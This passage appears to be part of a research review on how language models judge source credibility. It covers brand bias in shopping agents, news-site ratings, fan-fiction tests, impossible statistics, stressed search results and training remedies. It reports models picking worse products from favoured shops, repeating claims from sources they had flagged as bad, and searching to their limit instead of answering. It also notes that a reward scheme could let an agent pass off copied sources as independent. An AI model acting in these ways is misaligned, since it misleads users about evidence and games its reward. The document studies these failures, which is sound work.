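3. They showed each list several times in rotated order, so that they could compare the two items when each was in the same position.
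4. They combined the comparisons into a score for each site, allowing for which other sites it had competed against.

A score of +10 means a model would select the site's items 10 percentage points more often than comparable items from an average site. Every model favored some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. All 12 favored Walmart, but only two favored Target. Ten favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

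Song and colleagues next paired items so that one met exactly one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which a model selected only one of the two. Models chose the worse item in 68% of these cases when it came from a favored site and the better item came from an avoided site. They chose it in 2% of cases when the sites were reversed, and in 19% when both sites were neutral. These percentages are medians across models and types of search.

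The gap between 68% and 2% probably overstates the effect of the name, because the researchers used the same searches to decide which sites were favored and to count these wins. If a site's extracts were unusually clear, for example, models would select its items more often, which would make the site look favored and also help its worse items win. Hiding the names and web addresses lowered the scores of favored sites by 5.8 points on average and raised those of avoided sites by 5.9. This weakened the preference but did not remove it, so other differences between the items probably mattered too.

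A relabeling test gives cleaner evidence. The researchers swapped the web addresses of two items that met the same requirements, without changing the items' text. In every model and every type of search, items did better with the favored address. The difference for products ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. It was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 2.5 to 24 for hotels, where a few of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

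Models seem to use a source's name partly to fill in missing information. When a user set a price limit and an extract gave no price, some models justified choosing a favored shop by reasoning that it usually had low prices. Song and colleagues tested this on five models, using pairs of products. The table shows how often each model chose the favored shop.

| Model | No change | Same suitable price added to both | Told the address has nothing to do with price | Told the other shop is usually cheap |
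|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Adding the price reduced the preference in every model, though only slightly in Qwen3.5. Again, telling the models to disregard the address had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was cheap did work, but nobody should use that prompt without knowing whether the claim is true. An agent that can open the page should look up the price instead.

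Source preferences show little sign of fading as models improve. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, and Song and colleagues found stronger ones in the newer models of the two families they compared.

### How well models rate news sites

A strong preference is useful if the favored sources are better. One way to check is to compare models' ratings with those of experts, as Yang and Menczer (2023) did in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. In the 2025 version of the paper, they gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, without any content, and asked each model to rate every site's credibility from 0 to 1 or say that it did not know the site. They compared these ratings with the combined expert scores that Lin, Lasser and colleagues had compiled.

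On the sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts' ratings and 0.79 with each other. The models probably share much of their training text, so agreement between them adds little support to a rating.

Larger models more often declined to rate little-known sites, while smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Declining is the better response, because the agent can then look for information about the publisher. Seven of the nine models were more generous to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones, relative to the expert scores.

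*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a much higher correlation with professional ratings, 0.88, for a model that processes both images and text. But it covered only eight news brands, and the correlation's margin of error runs from 0.26 to 1. Ranking a few well-known brands is also easier than ranking thousands of obscure sites.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings. The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, but GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4 Maverick also called about a third of the reliable ones unreliable. The models made this mistake most often with right-leaning outlets.

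Suppose a model flags 90% of unreliable sites and 33% of reliable ones, and 800 of every 1,000 sites a reader visits are reliable. The model will flag 180 unreliable sites and 264 reliable ones, so about 59% of its warnings will be wrong. About 96% of the sites it doesn't flag will be reliable. An agent that skips every flagged site will lose a lot of good information, so agents should treat a flag as a reason to look further.

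### When a reputation is a good shortcut

Loru and colleagues also gave models only the outlets' web addresses. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78 with the address and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o Mini scored 0.77 and 0.79, respectively. The researchers suggest that models may mostly recall associations from training instead of evaluating what they read. Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

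The result is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because NewsGuard rates matters such as whether an outlet corrects its errors and says who owns it, and a homepage may reveal little about either. An experienced journalist could also rate many outlets from their names, and might learn little more from today's headlines. An outlet's reputation is often better evidence of its reliability than its front page. The criticism is more serious when a model has to judge whether a particular article is right.

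Suppose that 90% of a newspaper's health stories are sound, compared with 40% of a blog's. An agent reads a story from each, and neither identifies the study it is based on. If 5% of sound stories and 50% of unsound ones leave this out, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The agent's confidence should fall from 90% to 47% for the newspaper's story and from 40% to 6% for the blog's. An agent that relied on the source's name alone would still be 90% sure of the newspaper's story.

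Suppose instead that both stories link to a study, and the agent opens it and finds that it supports the claim. If this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 50, the agent's confidence in the claim should rise to 99.8% for the newspaper and 97% for the blog. Checking the study removes most of the large difference that the source's name made to the agent's confidence. A source's reputation is therefore most useful when the agent can't check the content, or when checking isn't worth the effort.

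By this standard, the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment had good reason to use the source, because nothing else distinguished the two tables. The same is true of some of the choices between identical articles in Khan and colleagues' study, although a journal's name is no reason to think that one of two equivalent abstracts is better written. The search results are harder to judge, because a shopper might reasonably accept a product that lacks one requested feature in order to buy from a shop that handles returns well. Song and colleagues did not count such advantages unless the user had asked for them, so some choices of worse items may have been sensible. They also found that sites with better items tended to get higher scores, which suggests that the preferences partly reflect real differences. But this average tendency does not justify passing over a better hotel when the extract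 already shows what the user asked for.

A model could also learn a ranking of sources that is right on average and apply it in cases where it is wrong. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they argue that no ranking is right in every context, since lobbyists can capture institutions and some individuals know things that official accounts leave out. A city's website is probably the best source for the date its mayor resigned. But the city has a stake in whether she resigned because of a bribe, and a model that always ranks government first would give a denial from the city too much weight.

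## How language models handle weak content and degraded search results

A page's content, as well as its publisher, can make it look unreliable. The page may be fiction, contain an impossible number or read like an advertisement. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some language models missed these signs, while others could describe the problem with a source but still repeated its claims.

### Fan fiction and anonymous posts

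Ahdritz and Kleiman built their Synthetic Media Literacy Test (SMeL Test) around invented agencies, crimes and disasters, so a model could learn about them only from the documents it received. They had GPT-4o write these documents in styles ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to Reddit, fan fiction, unsigned conspiracy theories and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a story recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

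The test has three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document is fan fiction, a 4chan post or an unsigned text, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different numbers, and the model should answer with the reliable one's. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and should leave out anything found only in the unreliable one. The prompt always tells the model to discard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often four models failed, with ranges across the different sources.

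| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer from a bad source | 99–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Follow the better of two conflicting sources | 10–34% | 1–7% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Keep a bad source out of a summary | 20–79% | 24–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

Every model tested could identify the better sources when prompted. Most also followed the better source when two disagreed. But when a bad source was the only one available, three of these four models repeated its claim almost every time.

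A model that always answered "I don't know" would get a perfect score on the first task, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead could partly reflect general caution. A version of the second task provides some evidence for this. It used 413 pairs of real news articles, with one article in each pair from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site. The researchers added a conflicting detail to each pair, such as the color of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro said "I don't know" in 22% of cases. In one, it explained that Reuters was more trustworthy than the other source, but still didn't give Reuters's answer.

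The summaries are also harder to judge when the weaker source is Reddit. All four models used Reddit material in more than half of their summaries, which the test counts as a failure. But Reddit sometimes has accurate first-hand information, and a summary could reasonably include it if it named the source.

o4-mini, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They did much better than GPT-4o when sources disagreed, with a few exceptions. The advantage was less consistent in the summaries, where o3 used the unreliable source more often than GPT-4o did in 11 of 12 pairings, although one of these was almost a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but in one case it began by noting that a fan fiction story was not a factual source, then drafted a vague sentence based on the story, and finally named the story's invented grant program in its summary.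 Its reasoning had identified the problem, but the warning had no effect by the end.

These models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models would do. But later experiments on newer models showed a similar gap between what the models could identify and what they did.

### An impossible statistic among four sources

Pradhan and Goley placed models in a workplace group chat where four sources gave different estimates. In one version, an analyst at an investment firm says that a company keeps 49% of its customers, while the other three sources say 80% to 85%. The analyst describes 18 months of data on 2,400 customer accounts and gives a 95% range of 46% to 52%. Another version changes only the range, to 48.97% to 49.03%, and adds a tiny p-value. A range that narrow is impossible with 2,400 accounts because it would require about 10 million.

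Two other settings contained flaws that were harder to spot. In a chat about disease, the analyst reported a correlation higher than the underlying measurements could support. In one about advertising, the analyst reported a p-value (the probability of seeing so strong a result by chance) of 0.00003 for an experiment that had divided 14 regions into two groups of seven. There are only 3,432 ways to divide them, so a test that compares the actual division with all the possible ones can't give a p-value below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003.

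The researchers first showed six models each claim by itself and asked for a statistical review. The models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw. All six models found the impossible range at least 95% of the time. Five found the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of cases, but GPT-5.4 found it in only 20%. None found the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time.

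The researchers then put the same claims into the group chat and measured how far the model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources (0%) toward the analyst's estimate (100%). When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 68% of the way if the analyst's statistics were valid and 67% if they were impossible. On average across models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did, beyond the influence of a description of the method alone. For example, if the description alone moved a model 50% of the way to the analyst's estimate and valid statistics moved it 60%, impossible ones would move it about 57%.

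Some trust in the analyst was reasonable, since the method was sound and a sensible reader might suspect a typing error in the range. But an impossible number should not make the analyst more persuasive than giving no statistics. The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the models to choose the most credible source instead of making an estimate. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the statistics were impossible, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave only an estimate.

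When the analyst used impressive technical terms for a method that didn't suit the question, the analysis influenced the models little more than a bare estimate did. The models could therefore recognize a description of a suitable method, but they rarely checked whether the reported numbers were consistent with that method.

### Warnings and checklists

A general instruction to think critically made almost no difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried telling models to check that each source's statistics were consistent, and giving them a checklist of the types of error in the experiment. The table shows how far the models moved toward the analyst when the statistics were valid and when they were impossible.

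| Model | No warning | Told to check consistency | Given the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68% / 67% | 63% / 43% | 50% / 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% / 64% | 55% / 49% | 42% / 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% / 39% | 37% / 35% | 52% / 38% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24% / 24% | 20% / 20% | 48% / 36% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 71% / 65% | 55% / 46% | 81% / 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% / 48% | 43% / 29% | 54% / 26% |

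With the checklist, all six models became better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap between their reliance on the two grew from 1 point to 22 in Opus and from 10 to 28 in GPT-5.4. These results are more encouraging than Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that even the checklist produced blanket skepticism. That conclusion does fit what happened when they told Sonnet to check consistency, since its reliance on valid statistics fell by 17 points and its reliance on impossible ones by 15.

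Despite the improvement, the checklist had serious drawbacks in some models. Sonnet's reliance on valid statistics fell by 30 points, and Qwen and OLMo relied *more* on impossible statistics after reading the checklist. Pradhan and Goley also point out that the checklist was unrealistic because its writer has to know in advance what kinds of errors the sources contain.

### Evidence from inside the models

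Pradhan and Goley used linear probes on Qwen and OLMo to find out what the models were responding to. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates one property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. The researchers trained each probe on one subject, such as advertising, and tested it on another. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The probes distinguished suitable methods from unsuitable ones, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. They could not distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones in the group chat, where they scored 0.52 and 0.56, but they scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the models read the claim alone. The last two scores are somewhat inflated because they count a consistently wrong probe as successful. Even so, they suggest that information about the error was present when the model processed one claim and mostly absent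 when it combined four.

In another test, the researchers scrambled Qwen's representation of the analyst's message, then restored it one layer at a time to see when the original estimate returned. The message had a strong effect when the analyst was the only one who disagreed, and hardly any when most sources agreed with the analyst. The pattern was nearly the same whether the statistics were valid or impossible. The models were therefore easiest to mislead when a single source contradicted the rest, which is also when checking that source matters most.

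These tests examined the models before any written reasoning, and a probe this simple could miss information stored in a more complicated form. However, in the four models where the researchers could turn reasoning on or off, turning it on did not make the models better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones.

### Sensitivity to a speaker's motives

A seller's claim may contain no visible error, so a reader has to consider the seller's motive. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared language models with a formula for how much a listener should trust advice, given the speaker's intentions and incentives. In controlled experiments, the models discounted biased advice by close to the formula's values. With 300 sponsored YouTube adverts, however, the models' trust correlated only weakly with those values (below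 0.2).

Part of the drop could come from the formula, since a real speaker's motives are harder to quantify than those in a short written scenario. But the match improved substantially when the researchers drew the models' attention to intentions and incentives. The models could therefore allow for a motive, but often failed to do so when an advert contained many other details. An agent that reads a product review should probably first ask who paid for it.

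Pradhan and Goley also tested the effect of conflicts of interest by adding remarks to some messages in the group chat. The remarks changed the models' reliance on the analyst by only about 2 points, compared with 45 points for adding a method and valid statistics to a bare estimate. This small effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because the remarks were indirect. One was that a bank's analyst had also priced the company's previous funding round, with no explanation of why that mattered. Another was that the disease analyst's model had predicted an earlier surge, which sounds more like a reason to trust it.

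### Search results that get worse

The earlier experiments gave models a fixed set of documents, whereas a search agent can look for better ones. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a program that wrote a new document of about 100 words for each search. The program could write documents that looked untrustworthy, were irrelevant or contained false information. The study varied one property at a time, in none, half or all of the documents. It tested 12 systems on 400 questions under seven conditions, 33,600 runs in total, and allowed each system up to 100 searches per question.

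The untrustworthy documents had URLs from a list of misleading and fake news sites and used exaggerated clickbait language, such as "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game". Their facts were still supposed to be correct, so an agent could do very well in this condition by ignoring the warning signs, and caution could only lower its accuracy.

The table shows results for Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, and for GPT-5-mini at low and high reasoning effort.

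| System | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | All good | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| | Look untrustworthy | 79% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| | Irrelevant | 15% | 79% | 0% | 6% |
| | False | 11% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini (low) | All good | 71% | 15% | 14% | 0% |
| | Look untrustworthy | 62% | 16% | 23% | 0% |
| | Irrelevant | 31% | 25% | 44% | 0% |
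| | False | 29% | 26% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | All good | 63% | 4% | 1% | 32% |
| | Look untrustworthy | 33% | 4% | 0% | 63% |
| | Irrelevant | 24% | 5% | 1% | 70% |
| | False | 24% | 8% | 4% | 64% |

Search-R1 behaved almost the same whether a page looked like an encyclopedia or a junk site. This did no harm when the junk pages were accurate, but Search-R1 also answered confidently when every document was false. Suppose a similar agent finds only junk pages, which are all accurate for half of its questions and all false for the other half. If the pages' style still makes no difference, the agent will answer only about 45% of the questions correctly.

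GPT-5-mini reacted to the warning signs, but not always usefully. With high reasoning effort, it kept searching for better pages until it reached the limit. As a result, it gave about 30 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and avoided no wrong ones, since the pages were accurate. It would have been reasonable to give the answer and add that the only sources were poor. Declining after a few searches would also have taken less compute than making 100. When pages looked untrustworthy, DR-Tulu, an open research agent, ended 35% of its runs without a properly marked final answer, up from 11%.

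Some systems were worse at rejecting false documents than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent that the researchers trained, declined to answer 38% of the time when the documents were irrelevant but only 15% when they were false. Unlike an irrelevant document, a false one gives an answer to the question, which the agent has to check against something else.

The models often answered from memory instead. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, a well-known test based on Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini with medium reasoning effort answered 60% of these correctly when every document was false, and 66% with no documents at all. The other half came from BrowseComp-Plus, a newer and much harder test, on which almost no system was right when every document was false. A correct answer from bad evidence may therefore show only that the model already knew it.

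When half of the documents were false, an agent could also compare them, because the correct ones came from the same evidence and the false ones were not made to agree. If each document names an answer and no two false documents name the same one, the chance that at least two documents agree on the correct answer is 69% after four searches and 96% after eight. On the real web, an agent would first have to check that the agreeing pages rely on separate original evidence.

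These results may not apply directly to current search assistants, because the systems were mostly small and each search returned one document instead of a page of results. Some supposedly correct documents may also have been wrong. When people checked a sample, they judged 13 of 69 to contain errors. The differences between systems are too large for these errors to explain, but the errors may account for some of the wrong answers given when all the documents were supposed to be good.

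### What AI assistants cite

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026) asked four assistants that search the web about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, covering health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local issues. They rated the sites the assistants cited mainly with data from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets.

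| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Average sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Plainly bad sources were rare, but an assistant that cites more pages has more chances to include one. Most of the disinformation sites cited about the war in Ukraine had ties to Russian propaganda, so they were not merely careless. Careless sources probably fall mostly in the large group between good and plainly bad, which made up about 27% of GPT-5's rated sources. Other careless sources would be missing from these percentages because Vykopal and colleagues excluded sites without a rating.

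The choice of claims also made the task easier. Fact-checkers had already written about all of them, and 63% to 90% of chats, depending on the assistant, cited at least one fact-checking site. An assistant asked about an hour-old rumor would have no such article to find. An assistant may also cite a bad site to correct it, so a citation doesn't always mean the assistant accepted the site's claim.

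The researchers found little difference between prompts from someone checking a claim and prompts from someone who already believed it. When GPT-5 used its "thinking" mode, 86% of its sources were credible, compared with 70% otherwise. But the overall average implies that only about a tenth of its chats used that mode, and those chats may have been about claims with better sources available.

A second audit ranked the assistants almost in reverse. For *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems provided for 100 questions about shopping, facts, debates and other everyday subjects. A language model graded each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness and clear layout. GPT-5 came first, while Perplexity's Sonar Pro was among the bottom three and scored lowest for neutrality.

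The two audits don't necessarily conflict. Vykopal and colleagues asked about disputed claims through the assistants' ordinary websites and rated whole sites by credibility. Jin and colleagues asked broader questions and gave credit for qualities that have little to do with truth, such as few intrusive ads. A shopping page could be recent, relevant and easy to read yet exaggerate what a product does. Neither ranking is a good reason to trust one assistant on every subject.

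One SourceBench author works at Gensee, whose search tool came third, and so has an interest in the ranking. The researchers also adjusted their automatic grader to match scores that two graduate students gave to 45 pages, so the results depend on those students' view of what makes a page good. Neither fact shows that the ranking is wrong, and Gensee did not come first, but a reader should give more weight to the comparison between GPT-5 and Perplexity than to Gensee's position.

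### Failures of recognition and failures of use

A model that misses an error even when it is given the claim alone has failed to recognize the error. The impossible p-value is the clearest example, since finding it requires knowing how the test works and counting the possible divisions. Search-R1 may also fail to recognize junk pages, since its written reasoning almost never questioned a document's quality. This evidence is weaker because a model may detect a problem without writing it down.

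Opus found the impossible range every time when it reviewed the claim alone, but in the group chat it questioned the range in only about 15% of its reasoning. In 65% of those cases it still endorsed the analyst. So out of 1,000 chats, Opus would question the range in about 154 and withhold its endorsement in about 54 of those. Far more of its failures came from not checking the range than from noticing the problem and endorsing the analyst anyway.

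SpiqaDR had more trouble with the later step. When every document was irrelevant, most of its sampled reasoning noted this, including nearly all of the sample for HotpotQA, but it still gave a wrong answer 52% of the time. Telling such an agent to check its sources more carefully would probably help little, because it needs a rule for what to do after finding a problem, such as declining to answer after several useless searches.

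A sensible remedy for an agent like Opus is to check each important source separately before combining them. When the models reviewed single claims, they criticized all the valid ones too, so the agent should lower its trust in a source only if it finds a specific error that it can confirm. For the impossible range, the agent could calculate the correct range for 2,400 accounts, about 47% to 51%, and compare it with the reported one. This would catch the error without penalizing an analyst whose numbers were sound.

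## Training models to weigh sources

Warnings in a prompt did little to help most models use weak sources well, and sometimes made the results worse. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the text that models are trained on, the search results they receive, the answers that training rewards and the software that acts on their output.

### Labeling web pages during pretraining

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model usually gets no information about where a document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the names out for the last 10% of training because a model that had always seen them did badly without them.

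On ten standard tests, a small model trained this way averaged 56.7%, versus 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. The ordinary model needed 50% more text to catch up. But half of the one-point gain came from a single test, and scores fell on three of the ten. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that the labels also didn't make the model better at predicting text.

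The labels did make the model easier to steer. On a common-sense test, the model got 60.9% of the questions right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan. The model had evidently learned what kind of text goes with each address. That helps set the style of an answer, but it doesn't mean the model would give less weight to a 4chan post it was reading.

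To find out why the labels helped, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, and the average score stayed at 56.7%. The model therefore didn't need a meaningful name, but each string still identified one site, so the model could have learned which strings went with accurate pages. Short descriptions of each document's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6%. This result is more telling because it suggests that the gain may come mostly from grouping documents, which has little to do with trust.

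At least one released model has had similar training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes labels that give each document's type, language, subject and source. The developers added them to make training more efficient, not to improve the model's judgment of sources.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) provides more direct evidence that a model can learn to rely on a label. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them. The training text also included statements of who each alias was, each beginning with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always matched the answers, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. It absorbed more from the statements with the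 reliable tag, even though nothing in this second round rewarded it for doing so.

The difference was small, and it shrank when the tags were less consistent. Real publishers are much less consistent than tags that are always right or always wrong. As an exception, when the researchers asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag, a result that Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. The experiment also concerns what a model remembers from training, whereas a search agent has to weigh pages it is reading for the first time.

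### Reranking search results by source type

Search software for language models often ranks documents by how closely they match the question. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied this match by a number for the type of source:

score = similarity × reliability

They gave peer-reviewed papers a reliability of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated pages 0.30.

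A test of weighting documents by reliability used ten health questions and 120 documents. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. This gain is hard to interpret because "relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic, whoever had published it. Weighting by reliability should increase the share only if documents on the right topic tended to come from the higher-rated types of source, as they probably did in this small collection. The test did not measure whether a model's answers became more accurate.

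The collection also included ten false documents, all labeled as user posts or AI-generated pages. On average, 1.6 of them appeared in the top five before reranking and 1.4 afterwards, and the number rose for two of the ten questions. False documents with respectable labels were harder to push down the rankings. Labels can be wrong by accident. If software mistakes a content farm for an established news site, the farm's articles get a reliability of 0.75 instead of 0.30, which makes their scores two and a half times as high.

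Correct labels can also hide good evidence. Suppose an agent is looking into the mayor's resignation, and the local radio station that spoke to a council member is labeled an unknown source. Even with a similarity of 0.90, the station's report scores only 0.315, so a government page with a similarity of 0.36 ranks above it, and the agent may never see the report. Reserving one or two places for pages that match closely but come from low-rated sources would reduce this risk, though it would also let in more junk.

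### Fine-tuning against repetition

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. According to Schuster and colleagues, Pan and colleagues used it in 2024 to train models to use information about a source's credibility while writing an answer. Unlike a filter, this keeps weak documents available to the model, but someone still has to supply accurate credibility information.

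Schuster and colleagues themselves wanted to stop models from changing sides when the same table appeared twice. They made two copies of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and trained only one. The frozen copy saw two conflicting tables once each, and the other copy learned to give the same answer probabilities even when one table appeared twice:

loss = 0.2 × D(frozen on plain, trained on plain) + 0.8 × D(frozen on plain, trained on repeated)

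D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the frozen model gives the civil registry's date a probability of 70%, but repeating the social media table would lower the trained model's probability to 40%. The second term pushes it back toward 70%, and the first term keeps the trained model's other answers from drifting.

The researchers trained the model on newspapers and named individuals, then tested it on government offices and social media users. When a government table competed with an unattributed table that appeared twice, training cut the effect of the repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. These results also depended on a prompt telling the model to consider credibility.

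The method treats the frozen model's source preferences as correct, so it preserves bad ones along with good ones. It may also remove too much. After training, tables from two different users had an effect closer to that of one table naming both users, so the model might also ignore a second user who had learned the fact independently.

### When training turns a source into a shortcut

Song and colleagues showed that training can create a source preference without anyone intending it. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. Each pair concerned two products from different shops, and the better response always chose the product that met more of the user's requirements. They varied only how often the better product came from one "target" shop.

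They then offered the models two equally suitable products, one from each shop. The table shows how often three small models chose the target shop's product, first with invented shops and then with Amazon as the target against eBay, Etsy or AliExpress.

| Training pairs in which the target shop had the better product | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50% | 54–63% |
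| 50% | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% | 70–75% | 78–83% |
| 20% | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The training labels always identified the better product. But the shop's name predicted the label 80% of the time, and the models kept using the name when the two products were equally good. Training on balanced pairs prevented this with the invented shops and largely removed the models' existing preference for Amazon.

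Balancing is a good remedy when the content settles the question, as it did here. But it would be a poor way to train a model to read news, because it would teach the model that a careful newspaper and a gossip site are equally likely to be right. For news, the training examples should reflect how accurate each source is. They should also include plenty of cases in which the evidence in the text outweighs the publisher's reputation, such as a well-documented blog post that deserves more trust than an unsupported newspaper story.

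### Why rewarding the final answer is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For search agents, the score is often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Haochen Zhao and colleagues describe four attempts that all correctly answer "1945". The evidence behind them is very different:

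- One attempt cites two independent sources.
- Another cites three pages that all got the date from the same place.
- Another finds a source that disagrees and ignores it.
- Another cites a source that disagrees as though it agreed.

All four attempts score 1. A common training method compares each attempt's score with its group's average. If these four are the whole group, none is above average, so training doesn't favor any of them. If the group also contains wrong answers, training makes all four more likely, including the three with bad evidence.

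A reward of 1 for each correct answer slightly discourages relying on bad evidence, which should produce more wrong answers over many questions. Suppose answers are right 95% of the time when based on independent sources and 90% of the time when based on copies. Their average rewards then differ by only 0.05. The difference may disappear if the training questions have well-known answers that even careless sites get right.

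Rewarding a search agent only for correct answers can make it more careless. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained an agent this way and tested it on questions that each contained about ten facts to check. After training, it cited 3.5 pages per question, down from 3.8, and backed up 4.0 of the facts with evidence connected to its answer, down from 4.5. It became prone to answering from the last few clues in a question without checking the rest.

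### A reward for independent evidence

Zhao and colleagues score an answer by asking six questions in order:

1. Does its main claim cite a relevant page that the search actually found?
2. Do at least two cited pages support the claim?
3. Do those pages have at least two separate evidence roots?
4. If the sources disagree, does the answer notice?
5. If the sources agree, does the answer avoid claiming too much or too little? If they disagree, does it make clear which source reported what?
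6. If they disagree, does it give suitable weight to how authoritative, recent and consistent each source is?

The answer's label is the number of the first question it fails, or 7 if it passes every question that applies.

The researchers used this check on 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent, that had already passed a test of correctness. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that came from one evidence root, and another 32 missed a disagreement between sources. Only 85 passed the whole check. So an assistant that is usually right can still mislead readers about how much evidence supports its answers.

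However, the check considers a source's authority only when sources disagree, which is a weakness because a single root can be enough. The city's announcement of the mayor's resignation justifies 98% confidence, but an answer that cites only that announcement fails the second question. An answer that cites two independent gossip sites can get the top label if it doesn't overstate what they reported, even though together they justify only 32% confidence. When a search finds only one root, no honest answer can get a label above 3, so an agent could gain by passing off copies as independent reports whenever the scoring model fails to notice.

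To use the check in training, Zhao and colleagues needed a reward model, a model that scores another model's answers. Ordinary answers seldom reached the last questions, so the researchers rewrote real answers and added documents to real search results to produce enough examples of each failure. They had to watch for shortcuts like the shop names in Song and colleagues' experiment. At first, a simple rule based on date format, tidy text and short length could identify 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A reward model could have learned to spot those documents instead of judging the evidence, so the researchers made them look like the pages around them.

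Training raised a small reward model's labeling accuracy on 1,160 test answers from 38.3% to 83.9%. The researchers then used the reward model to train Qwen3 8B to write answers from fixed search results. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled Qwen3 8B's answers to 512 questions before and after this training.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no valid citation | 36% | 4% |
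| 2: only one supporting page | 8% | 1% |
| 3: only one evidence root | 24% | 34% |
| 4: missed a disagreement | 12% | 21% |
| 5: poor summary of the evidence | 10% | 24% |
| 6: poor weighing of a disagreement | 4% | 6% |
| 7: passed | 5% | 10% |
| Average label | 2.83 | 4.19 |

Much of the improvement came from citing sources at all. Among answers that had a valid citation, the average label rose from 3.88 to 4.32, a much smaller gain. More answers failed the third and fourth questions after training, partly because fewer had failed the earlier ones. The experiment didn't test whether the answers became more accurate, and the reward didn't depend on correctness. It also used only one starting model and mostly Chinese data.

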